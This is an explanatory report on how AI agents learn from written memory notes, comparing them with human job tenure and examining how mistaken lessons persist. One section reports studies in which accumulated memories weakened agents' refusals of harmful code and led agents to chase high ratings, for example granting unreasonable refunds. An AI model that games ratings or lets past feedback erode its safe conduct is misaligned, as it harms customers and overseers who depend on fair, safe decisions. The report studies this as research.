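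Most of this evidence comes from small models solving abstract puzzles, and Lenton and colleagues leave open how the harnesses would perform in other settings. They also report that prime-agent's ready-made Python skills, including one for refining its memory, failed to load in their runs, so its unprompted results might have been better if those skills had worked.

### Why the results differ

The results range from a large saving to a loss. Four features of the tests seem to explain most of the differences, though no study has varied all four together.

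Whether similar work comes back matters most when the agent stores something specific. A program for one ARC rule is very useful when that rule appears again and useless on a puzzle with a different rule. Guan and colleagues ordered their tasks so that about 70 percent of those that could reuse an earlier skill did so, but on average earlier tasks covered only 36 percent of the skills a task required. Memory could therefore help less, and their gains were smaller. It also matters whether a task comes back changed or identical. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues that arranges streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test memory and the combining of earlier skills. Lenton and colleagues count it among the benchmarks whose tasks appear only once or come back unchanged. When an identical task comes back, success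 doesn't show whether the agent learned the method or only saved its old answer. The billing company would want an agent that learned the method, because its tickets are never quite the same.

But repetition is not enough, since the board-game agents played the same segment 30 times and learned nothing in July. They got little feedback on why a playthrough had gone badly, and had to discover for themselves which events counted as objectives. In the disease sequence, where gains were also small, the agents never learned their scores. Database queries give clearer feedback, because a wrong column name returns an error at once. Clear feedback can also teach something narrower than the job. In Guan and colleagues' healthcare tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer questions rose from 0.321 to 0.857 when it worked in sequence, and it rose by the same amount without any skills. Part of that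 gain could come from learning the answer format the grader expected, a possibility that Guan and colleagues raise in setting out their study.

Stronger models write better notes and use them better, but they also need them less. GPT-4o built a larger library of skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because its skills tended to be fragments from single tasks. In the ARC test, the instructions about programs gave GLM a saving of 0.74 and the weaker Qwen only 0.03. Qwen's saving rose to 0.34 when it also received GLM's notes, which suggests that it had trouble writing good notes as well as using them. Clearer instructions can make up some of the difference. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports from Anthropic's post that more explicit instructions about memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one experiment. In Guan and colleagues'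 test, Opus 4.7 had the best average score from a fresh start but the smallest gain from working in sequence, 0.058 against 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Whether any of this carries over depends on what the agent stores. Agents that kept the examples they had paid for beat agents that kept their own summaries, and agents that kept tested programs beat both. The harness can check a program against the known examples before saving it, which it cannot do with advice in prose. The amount of text is a poor guide to performance. In Anthropic's *Pokémon* test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept ten and won four, according to IT之家. Because Fable 5 is a far stronger player, this comparison does not show that a short memory is better, only that a long one did not make up for a weaker model. Who writes the text seems to matter too. SkillsBench, a benchmark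 by Li and colleagues, tests the same agents with and without skills prepared by people. Guan and colleagues cite it for the finding that skills written by human experts make agents significantly better at the corresponding tasks.

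## Which parts of tenure can written notes replace?

Years in a job can give an employee knowledge of the workplace, practised skill, knowledge of people, trust and authority. They may also show that she suited the job from the start. Notes convey knowledge of the workplace well but practised skill much less well. Hardly anyone has tested whether notes can replace the rest.

### Knowledge of the place

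Memory helped agents most in tests where they could learn stable facts about one workplace, such as what a database's columns mean or how three shops' sales respond to prices. Each of these facts fits in a sentence, and an agent that reads the sentence knows the fact as well as the agent that wrote it.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, divide an agent's experience into four kinds of text: facts about the domain, such as a platform's limits and data formats; rules drawn from past failures, such as rechecking a field's format after the system rejects it; templates for operations that have worked repeatedly; and old cases arranged from easy to hard. They tested the design on six kinds of technical problem, including an assistant that keeps calling the same tool and a company search system that must respect access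 rights. The design matched or beat the best of four simpler methods on every problem, and one agent could use what another had learned.

The test was small, however. It used one case for each kind of problem and gave that case to the agent fifteen times with differently worded prompts, so the results provide little evidence of how the lessons would work on a new case.

Notes can only contain what somebody noticed and thought worth writing down. After four years in a job, a developer may sense that an invoice looks wrong before she can say why.

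### Practised skill

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit knowledge" to knowledge that people use but cannot fully state. Not every practised skill is tacit. For example, an agent that has saved a program for the Game of 24 doesn't need to practise the arithmetic. But an experienced player's written guide at first helped agents only a little when they played Epoch AI's board game.

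The best evidence on passing skill from experienced workers to new ones comes from studies of people. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The average chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. The workers' employer, a large software company, introduced a tool that read each chat as it happened and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. They could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

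The tool's maker had fine-tuned (further trained) a GPT model on past conversations, labelled by whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the worker was a top performer. The model could therefore learn habits that nobody had written down as rules, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis.

Most workers who got the tool received it between autumn 2020 and early 2021, at different times because the maker could train only a few people each week. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate its effect:

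$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems worker *i* solved per hour in month *t*. The term $\delta_t$ controls for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season. The term $\alpha_i$ controls for the worker's lasting ability, and $X_{it}$ is the worker's tenure in months. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the worker has the tool and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the tool's effect. The estimate was 0.30 problems an hour, a 15 percent rise on the earlier average of 1.97.

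Managers chose when each worker got the tool, so the timing was not random. However, a pilot in August 2020 randomly assigned the tool among about 50 workers. The researchers could identify only the 22 who received it, and compared them with colleagues who did not yet have it. They found a similar effect.

New and less skilled workers gained most. Workers in the bottom fifth for skill solved 36 percent more problems an hour with the tool, while those in the top fifth gained nothing. Newcomers started at about 1.8 problems an hour with or without it. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5.

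The result shows that chat transcripts contain much of what separates an experienced support worker from a new one. It doesn't show that a playbook could have passed this on, because the experience was passed on through the model's weights. The company already had technical documents and weekly coaching sessions, and newcomers without the tool still needed most of a year. This counts against written guidance, but the coaching was weak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that managers often just pointed to a bad number, such as slow handling times, without suggesting how to improve it.

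The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, so the researchers could check whether workers had learned anything themselves. During these outages, workers who had used the tool for a month were little faster than before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The gain appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, but they suggest that people turned the advice into skill by trying it on customers. An AI agent whose weights stay fixed can't do this, so it still has to read the suggestions however many chats it has handled.

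A model trained on past chats also helps less with problems that rarely appear in them. The tool shortened chats by 14 percent on moderately rare problems but by 11 percent on the rarest, for which the model had seen few examples. The reduction was about 10 percent on the most common problems, which experienced workers already knew how to handle. With the tool, the most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of customers' problems and got slightly lower customer ratings, perhaps because accepting a passable suggestion was easier than writing a better answer.

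Later evidence from Alibaba's customer service is less favourable. *Generative AI in Action*, a field experiment there, found in 2026 that an AI assistant improved how workers dealt with customers but not how often they solved the problem, and that it disrupted top performers' work. Alibaba's workers served consumers, whereas the earlier study covered long technical chats with businesses, so the 15 percent may not carry over to simpler support work.

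### Knowledge of people

A note can record that Maria in finance understands how refunds are taxed and that the sales director wants to hear bad news early. Claude Code and ChatGPT already keep similar notes about their users.

We don't know whether such notes make an agent better at a job. The customer-support study doesn't test this, because its workers worked alone and the company gave each chat to whoever was free. The closest test is the poker sequence in Continual Learning Bench, where a notepad made Claude Sonnet 4.6 play worse, but the opponents were rule-following programs, which are a poor model of the people in a finance department.

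During a person's tenure, colleagues also get to know them. Maria answers the developer's messages quickly because she knows the developer, and an agent's memory store doesn't change what Maria thinks of the agent.

### Trust and authority

After four years, the developer at the billing company is allowed to change an invoice without asking. A note reading "You may correct invoices under £100" can tell an agent about a permission, but only if a manager has granted it. If the agent wrote the note itself after one correction that caused no problems, the company has not given it permission.

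Written records can still help a manager decide how much authority to give an agent. The company could log every invoice the agent corrected and every correction a person had to reverse, then raise the limit if the record stayed good. This resembles how an employee earns trust, and an agent that handles hundreds of invoices a week would build a record much faster. A log doesn't measure everything that people judge in a colleague, such as whether she would admit a mistake that nobody had noticed. The studies of agent memory described so far haven't tested how much authority companies give agents based on such records, or whether it turns out well.

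### Match quality

Notes can't make a model suit a job it is bad at. The kind of cheat sheet that let GPT-4o solve nearly every Game of 24 puzzle barely helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A company can find out how well an agent fits a job much sooner than it can with an employee. It can give several models the same fifty old tickets, compare the results and keep the best model. This benefit comes from rerunning the work, so a company would have it even if its agents kept no notes.

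### What notes can do that an employee's memory cannot

A new support worker costs money before becoming good at the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that yearly turnover in contact centres is 60 percent and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000. A centre with 100 workers would therefore lose $600,000 to $1.2 million a year. Much of what it loses when workers leave is experience that their replacements have to acquire again.

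Once an agent saves a lesson to a shared store, every other agent that reads the store can use it the same day. A supervisor can read, correct or delete the lesson, which nobody can do with a colleague's habit. If the store keeps old versions, the supervisor can also restore an earlier one. The line about the test database also stays in the store when a developer leaves the billing company.

Organisations lose knowledge even when most of their people stay. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, examined this with production records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. Work on learning by doing had usually measured a yard's experience by all the ships it had ever built. They let that experience decay:

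$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + q_t$$

$K_t$ is the yard's stock of knowledge in month *t*, $q_t$ is the number of ships it built that month, and $\lambda$ is the share of old knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If $\lambda$ were 1, the yard would forget nothing, but the estimates were well below 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, which is within the estimated range, a yard that stopped building would keep $0.75^{12}$, or about 3 percent, of its knowledge after a year.

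The formula also limits how much experience a yard can accumulate, even if the yard never stops building. If a yard builds 10 ships a month and $\lambda$ is 0.75, its stock of experience levels off at $10/(1-0.75) = 40$ ships, so after 300 ships it works as though it had built 40.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found slower but still substantial forgetting in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. His estimates imply that about 61 percent of the firm's experience survived from one year to the next, or roughly 96 percent a month. Experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next.

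An estimate of $\lambda$ doesn't show how the knowledge was lost. Workers may leave, skills may fade with disuse, or a design change may make old methods useless. Notes protect best against the first of these, because they remain after a worker leaves. They don't help when a change in the work makes them wrong.

Shipyards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so some knowledge did pass to them, but once a yard was running, it didn't seem to benefit from what other yards were learning. Agents that read from a shared store of notes could in principle keep learning from each other.

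### Should the weights change instead?

Written notes are a poor way to pass on practised skill, which is the main argument that agents need weights that change as they work. Researchers call updating weights this way continual learning, although some also use the term for learning from notes.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Dwarkesh's essay on the podcast later in 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In 2026 Jessy Lin, a founder of the start-up Engram, made a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. She argued that models are already intelligent enough but lack an understanding of each new job, and that developers should train this understanding into the weights as deeply as what the models learned in their original training. Engram sells this approach, so she has a stake in it. The customer-support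 tool is probably the best practical example for her case, since its weights carried habits that the company's documents and coaching had not.

The usual obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting. A model stores what it knows across all its weights, so training on new material can overwrite the old. One workaround, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones beside them. This works for modest changes but not for learning a very different skill. Google researchers have proposed new designs, including Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Their test model, HOPE, was tiny compared with commercial ones, and Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted that it was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the model probably just forgets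 a little less. But the forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume.

Others argue that agents can get most of the benefit without changing their weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that developers need only keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that models need far more training text than a person ever reads, but once trained they learn and adapt well within a long context window. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* argues that older models brought up stored notes where they didn't belong and newer ones are better at recognizing when to ignore them, so ordinary memory files could become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

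Text also has practical advantages. *Continual Learning in Token Space* notes that people can read and debug a written memory and move it to another system. Changing the weights also leaves hard problems open, such as which experiences to learn from and how to avoid learning too much from a few of them. The essay acknowledges that accumulating a log in the context window isn't enough, because someone or something has to condense it.

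Newer models improved with use on two benchmarks, the database sequence and Epoch AI's board game, which counts against the strongest form of Dwarkesh's claim that models hardly improve with use. But neither test came close to the six months on the job that he had in mind.

The same database partly supports Lambert's position, since a newer model without memory beat an older one with it. But a model can't learn from scaling which of the billing company's customers pay late, so it will still need some way to learn about the workplace, however good it becomes.

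In the Continual-ARC results, saved programs did well on familiar rules, but only retraining the weights helped much on new ones. This fits the split between knowledge of the workplace and practised skill. However, a company already using the best model would have no stronger one for it to imitate during retraining.

A company could use both written notes and trained weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, favour giving models distinct memory modules. The brain offers a precedent, since the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. The billing agent could keep the line about the test database in its playbook, where a developer can quickly correct it, and the company could train a small set of extra weights once it had thousands of solved tickets.

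Cost would partly determine which parts of tenure written notes can replace. Dwarkesh argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a large company with many agents could run its own version of the weights efficiently, while a single user with a private version might get less than a hundredth of the efficiency. A single user can keep separate notes in a text file for almost nothing.

Safety may matter more. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in 2026 that safety tests passed before release may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning afterwards. In another interview that February, Amodei doubted that continual learning was necessary and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe. Notes can also change an agent's behaviour after testing, but a developer can open the file and see what changed.

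## Why do mistaken lessons persist?

A mistaken lesson looks the same as a sound one in a memory file, and an agent that loads it will probably act on it. The mistake then affects the transcripts that later lessons come from, so it can survive even after somebody deletes the original note.

### How one error becomes lasting

Suppose Monday at the billing company had gone differently. Eleven tests fail because of leftover rows in the test database. A colleague happens to reset the database before the agent runs the tests again, so they pass. The agent doesn't know about the reset and saves the line "The billing tests fail at random. Run them again until they pass."

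The line leaves out its evidence, which was two test runs on one morning. On Tuesday another agent run loads the line as a fact about the workplace. The tests fail again, and instead of looking for the cause, the agent reruns them four times, until somebody resets the database and they pass. A reviewer accepts the fix. Tuesday's transcript contains a second case in which rerunning the tests seemed to work. After a month there may be a dozen such transcripts, and a model condensing them into a playbook would find what looks like a well-supported rule. Then a test fails because of a real bug that appears only in some runs. The agent reruns the test until it passes, and the bug reaches customers.

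Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process error reproduction and write it as a chain:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

Here $s_{\text{parent}}$ is the faulty lesson, $e_j$ is the transcript of a run that read it, $H$ is the set of records that a model later reviews, and $s_{\text{candidate}}$ is the new lesson that the model draws from them. Deleting $s_{\text{parent}}$ does not change $e_j$, so a developer could remove the line about random failures and find a new version the following week, drawn from Tuesday's transcript.

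Their remedy is to store transcripts and results but not lessons. The agent writes guidance for each task from the old records and discards it afterward. They tested this with three models on three benchmarks (household chores in a text world, online shopping and simple science experiments), using tasks that had not contributed to the memory. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, a plain agent completed 40.6 percent of tasks. The figure was 49.0 percent for an agent that retrieved stored lessons, 53.5 percent for one that retrieved old transcripts, and 59.9 percent for one that wrote temporary guidance.

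Stored lessons were better than no memory but worse than the records they were drawn from. Reproduced errors may not be the only cause of this gap, because temporary guidance also fits each task more closely. Wang and colleagues found that earlier lessons were associated with later ones, which is consistent with error reproduction but does not prove it. Their method can still pass on mistakes through the transcripts it keeps.

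An error can also survive without a new run, when a model rewrites its notes from the previous version. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this self-consistency bias. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that forbidding the model to rewrite old entries raised its score by 6.8 points. Hiding those entries as well while the model wrote new ones brought the total gain to 26.8 points, which suggests that old lessons bias new ones.

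### Agents copy the cases they retrieve

A wrong entry does harm only if agents follow it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents follow their stored entries. They used three agents that store whole past cases, each a task and the agent's answer, and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one plans a car's path (2,000), and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices (1,200). All three ran on GPT-4o-mini in the main tests.

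Xiong and colleagues found that the more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, a pattern they call experience-following. This helps when the stored answer is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and may save its own wrong answer as another example.

They compared several rules for what to add and delete. A strict check added a case only if its answer matched the known correct one, which stood in for a careful human reviewer. A coarse check let a language model decide. Some versions also deleted cases that had proved unhelpful. If the agent had retrieved case $i$ on $f_i$ tasks, and $\Phi_m$ was the check's score for the $m$-th of them, the program deleted the case when

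$$f_i > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}\Phi_m \le \beta$$

The minimum number of uses, $n$, stops the program from judging a case on one or two unlucky tasks, and $\beta$ is the lowest acceptable average.

| Rule for the memory store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the 100 to 180 starting cases | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
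| Add cases that pass the coarse check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add cases that pass the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Coarse check, with deletion of unhelpful cases | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Strict check, with deletion of unhelpful cases | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Adding every case did worse than adding none, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. Deletion helped when the strict check scored the cases, but it hurt two of the three agents when the coarse check did, because an unreliable judge also removes good examples. The store could be much smaller without harm. When the program also deleted rarely used cases, the health-records agent kept 248 cases and got 42.9 percent right, compared with 2,411 cases and 13.0 percent when it saved everything.

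Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored answers with correct ones to see how much of the loss came from copied errors. Performance improved at once. Agents that saved everything or used the coarse check fell further behind their corrected versions as the tasks went on, while the agent with the strict check eventually caught up.

The strict check requires the right answer, which a company seldom has for past work. These agents also copied complete worked examples, and a one-sentence lesson may influence them less. But the pattern was similar with the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

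### The self-confirmation trap

Without a known answer, many designs let the agent grade its own run. The June 2026 paper *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* by Zhu, Qi and colleagues argues that this makes errors especially likely to enter the memory store. The reasoning that led the agent to a wrong action also makes the action look right afterward. If $c(\tau)$ is 1 when the run $\tau$ is correct and 0 when it is not, and $v(\tau)$ is 1 when the agent approves it, the trap is a high value of

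$$P\big(v(\tau)=1 \mid c(\tau)=0\big)$$

In one example, an agent tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the airline's rules forbid, and the airline's system rejects the payment. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the next agent also tries to pay with a certificate.

The revised version of *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the definition of a trap. A stored lesson counts as one only if it recommends or justifies an error the agent made during the run, so an accurate record of a failure does not count.

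1. Execute: two agents with different base models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. Distil: a third model compares the four transcripts with the task's rules and the feedback from its tools, then proposes up to three lessons.
3. Verify: the two models that did the task review each proposed lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve.

Human annotators checked the lessons stored from simulated retail-service tasks without knowing which method had produced them. When one agent reflected on its own run, 22 percent of the lessons were traps. The share was 16 percent for ReasoningBank, 11 percent for a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts, and 5 percent for the three-step method. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons each method stored, so a lower share does not necessarily mean fewer traps.

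The unanimous vote rejected 88 percent of wrong proposals, but also 18 percent of correct ones. On retail, airline and telecom tasks not used to build the memory, the agent succeeded in 85.1 percent of attempts, compared with 81.1 percent for the four-attempt ReasoningBank and 76.4 percent with no memory. The reviewers only read transcripts and never tried out a lesson, so a misunderstanding that both models share will get through.

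Zhu and colleagues also picked new tasks for which the agent would retrieve a confirmed trap and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions.

| The trap lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The model still made the error in 30 percent of runs without the lesson, because it was already prone to that error. Unlike a correction, removing the lesson does not warn the model against the error. The 60 runs include repeats of the same tasks, and the researchers do not say how many different tasks there were.

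### Superstitious learning

Organisations made this kind of mistake long before AI agents existed. In their 1988 review *Organizational Learning*, Barbara Levitt and James March described how organisations turn experience into routines, which people who join later take over without the history that produced them. Levitt and March call learning superstitious when people feel sure they have learned something but have misjudged the link between action and result. Almost any routine seems to work in very good times or when targets are low, and every routine seems to fail in very bad times or when targets are high.

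Much of this applies to agents. Tuesday's agent inherits a routine without its history, and if no test ever fails, every lesson in the playbook will appear to work. But Levitt and March were writing about people's conviction, whereas the line about random failures persists because the harness loads it every morning, whether or not anyone believes it. A company can also test an agent's lesson in a way that Levitt and March's organisations couldn't test theirs. It can't repeat last year with a different sales strategy, but it can give an agent the same old ticket twenty times with the lesson and twenty times without it.

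*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the closest test of superstitious learning in agents. It used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. In logs of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted previous run, an agent picked the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model, which could see the log, then chose a tool for the next run.

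Across eleven models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time when they read the lesson and 0.4 percent when they read an irrelevant note. Both groups knew that the last run had failed, so the difference came from the lesson. The effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 when it did not. Without that statement, avoiding the better tool is less clearly a mistake, since a recent failure might come from a fault that nobody has fixed. The effect was as high as 35 points for one model and below 10 for five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

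The instructions for writing lessons seem to matter. ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs call for concrete recovery procedures, which probably leads a model to write a lesson even when there is none. When Nakayashiki also tried a single instruction for successes and failures that let the model answer that nothing needed to change, the rate of choosing the worse tool fell to 3.1 percent. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no comparable effect, although superstitious learning would predict one. These sessions had a long log to check against, which most agents with a playbook lack.

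### Accurate lessons that weaken safe behaviour

A true lesson can still make an agent behave worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful change in self-improving agents, and they test several ways it can happen, including through memory. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and summarise its strategies. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4 percent with the strategies in its context window. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, although the model's weights had not changed.

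In a second test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and ratings, then a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In a medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action in more than 60 percent of cases. None of the models did so without the history. They designed these cases to mislead, so the figure does not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

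They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. That lesson may well have been true, since refunds can please customers, but the company wanted fair decisions and the memory recorded only ratings.

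Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without questioning it. When they instructed agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, and the average rate of harmful choices in the second test fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Both rates were still worse than without memory.

### The Pokémon location error

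Anthropic's research post of 6 November 2026 contains a clear example of an agent that was misled by its own note and later corrected. The Hungarian site Qubit describes it in detail in *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket*. Claude was playing *Pokémon Red* and had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A player who steps off a one-way ledge near the entrance drops back onto the road that led there and cannot climb straight back up.

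Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark. The building is by the cave's western entrance, but Claude had written down that it was on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it thought it had already passed the cave. Claude dropped off the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town. That run never reached Cerulean City, the next destination beyond the cave.

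The researchers then ran dreaming, Anthropic's offline review, on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the contradiction and corrected the building's location. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

The case shows that a wrong note can cause the same failure repeatedly, and that checking notes against a transcript can find and fix the error. It doesn't show how often either happens. Anthropic chose the example and tested its own model. The press accounts describe only one run with the wrong note and one with the corrected note. A run with the note deleted, or several runs of each kind, would show how much of the improvement came from the correction. The accounts also don't give the number of errors that dreaming missed or introduced.

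This error was also easy to catch, because the log contained the building's true position. The billing company's note about random failures would be much harder to correct. Monday's transcript shows tests that failed and then passed with no change to the code, which agrees with the note. A review of the transcript would find nothing wrong, because the colleague's reset happened outside the agent's view.

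### What repair needs

Dreaming could correct the note about the Pokémon Center only because the session log still existed. Claude Code keeps its memory files longer than its transcripts, so a note can remain after the only record that could disprove it is deleted. A company that wants to check its agents' lessons has to keep the transcripts, or at least the passages behind each lesson, for as long as it keeps the lessons.

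A reviewer also has to know which transcript to read. Citing the Pokémon case, Eric Thomas, a French technology writer, advises separating confirmed decisions from guesses, dating anything that changes and keeping the document that justifies each rule. In an agent's playbook, the last step would mean recording the source session beside each lesson, as the IBM system does with its tips. A developer who followed a link to Monday's session could see that the claim about random failures rested on two test runs, and could then check the database's own log for the reset.

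Reviewing notes takes computing time, so a company can't recheck all of them every night. According to Qubit, Anthropic's researchers suggest checking notes more often if they go out of date quickly or the agent uses them a lot. Notes that load at the start of every task need similar care, since an error in one affects all later work.

The review can also be wrong, because the same kind of model writes the corrections. Dreaming doesn't change the old memory store, so a developer can compare the two versions and discard the new one. Agents that edit their notes in place need saved versions so that a developer can do the same. But restoring last week's playbook doesn't undo the runs that followed the bad lesson. The company should also record which lessons each run had in its context window, so that the next review can exclude transcripts in which, for example, an agent kept rerunning the tests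 because a note told it to.

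## Can an agent tell which of its own lessons help?

Comparing a lesson with its transcript can reveal factual errors, but a reasonable lesson can still make an agent do worse. Most memory systems let the model that wrote a lesson judge whether it helps. Pham and colleagues checked the models' choices against task success in 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark. On average, agents scored 53.8 out of 100 when they kept only the lessons their own system rated most useful, and 53.9 when the researchers picked lessons at random up to the same total length.

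### Three playbooks from one procedure

The researchers ran two memory systems, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, with three open models of 9 to 31 billion weights (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B). The tasks came from AppWorld, which simulates apps; WebShop, where an agent finds and buys a described product; and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In each combination, the system wrote three playbooks from the same training tasks, in a different order each time. The researchers then scored every playbook on new tasks.

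ACE was tested on AppWorld with either pass/fail or per-test feedback. The model that writes the lessons saw only whether a task succeeded in the first case, and the result of each check in the second.

| ACE playbooks | No playbook | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass/fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, per-test | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
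| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 31B, ALFWorld | 50.6 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

The worst playbook lowered the 27B model's score by 69.6 points compared with using no playbook. Chance in the scoring cannot explain a gap that large, because rescoring the same playbook changed the result by at most 5 points. In the second row, one order of the training tasks produced lessons that helped a little, and the other two produced lessons that lowered the score sharply. Dynamic Cheatsheet's effect also varied on WebShop, where one of its sheets raised the 9B model's score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0.

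A company that writes one playbook and gets a good result therefore can't assume that the same procedure will work for its next team.

### A rule with 123 helpful tags

One lesson in the first of the 27B model's pass/fail playbooks told the agent to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument" to `complete_task`, the command that ends every AppWorld task. ACE's Reflector, the role that reads transcripts and marks lessons, tagged this one helpful 123 times and never harmful.

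Many AppWorld tasks require an action, such as removing songs from a playlist, but no answer. An agent that gives one anyway fails the answer check. When the prompt included the group of 14 lessons that contained this rule, the 27B model gave needless answers on 69.0 percent of such tasks, compared with 37.5 percent without the group. The whole group lowered task success by an estimated 31.8 points.

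Pass/fail feedback helped produce the rule. It showed the Reflector that tasks had failed but not which check had failed, so the Reflector wrote advice based on a guess about the checker. With per-test feedback, it wrote no such rule, but two of the three playbooks it produced that way for the same model still did harm.

The 9B model tagged most of its harmful lessons as harmful, while the larger 27B and 31B models gave theirs almost only helpful tags. Across 81 groups of lessons, the tags were weakly related to the measured effects, with a rank correlation of 0.21 (1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship).

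### The missing comparison

ACE loads its whole playbook for every task, so every transcript comes from an agent that had the `complete_task` rule in its prompt. The rule looks useful when the agent follows it and succeeds, but when the agent fails, the Reflector may attribute the failure to something else. The transcripts can't show how often the agent succeeds without the rule, which the Reflector would need to measure the rule's effect.

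Counting successes and failures does not reliably show which lessons help. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes giving each memory two counters, one for successes and one for failures in runs that retrieved it. In a simulation that retrieved memories at random, the success rates ranked memories almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.89. When hard tasks tended to retrieve different memories from easy ones, the correlation fell to about −0.33. A note on the billing company's most tangled invoices would be ranked too low for this reason, because the harness would retrieve it only for tickets that often fail anyway. A useless note can also gain credit when it is retrieved alongside a good one.

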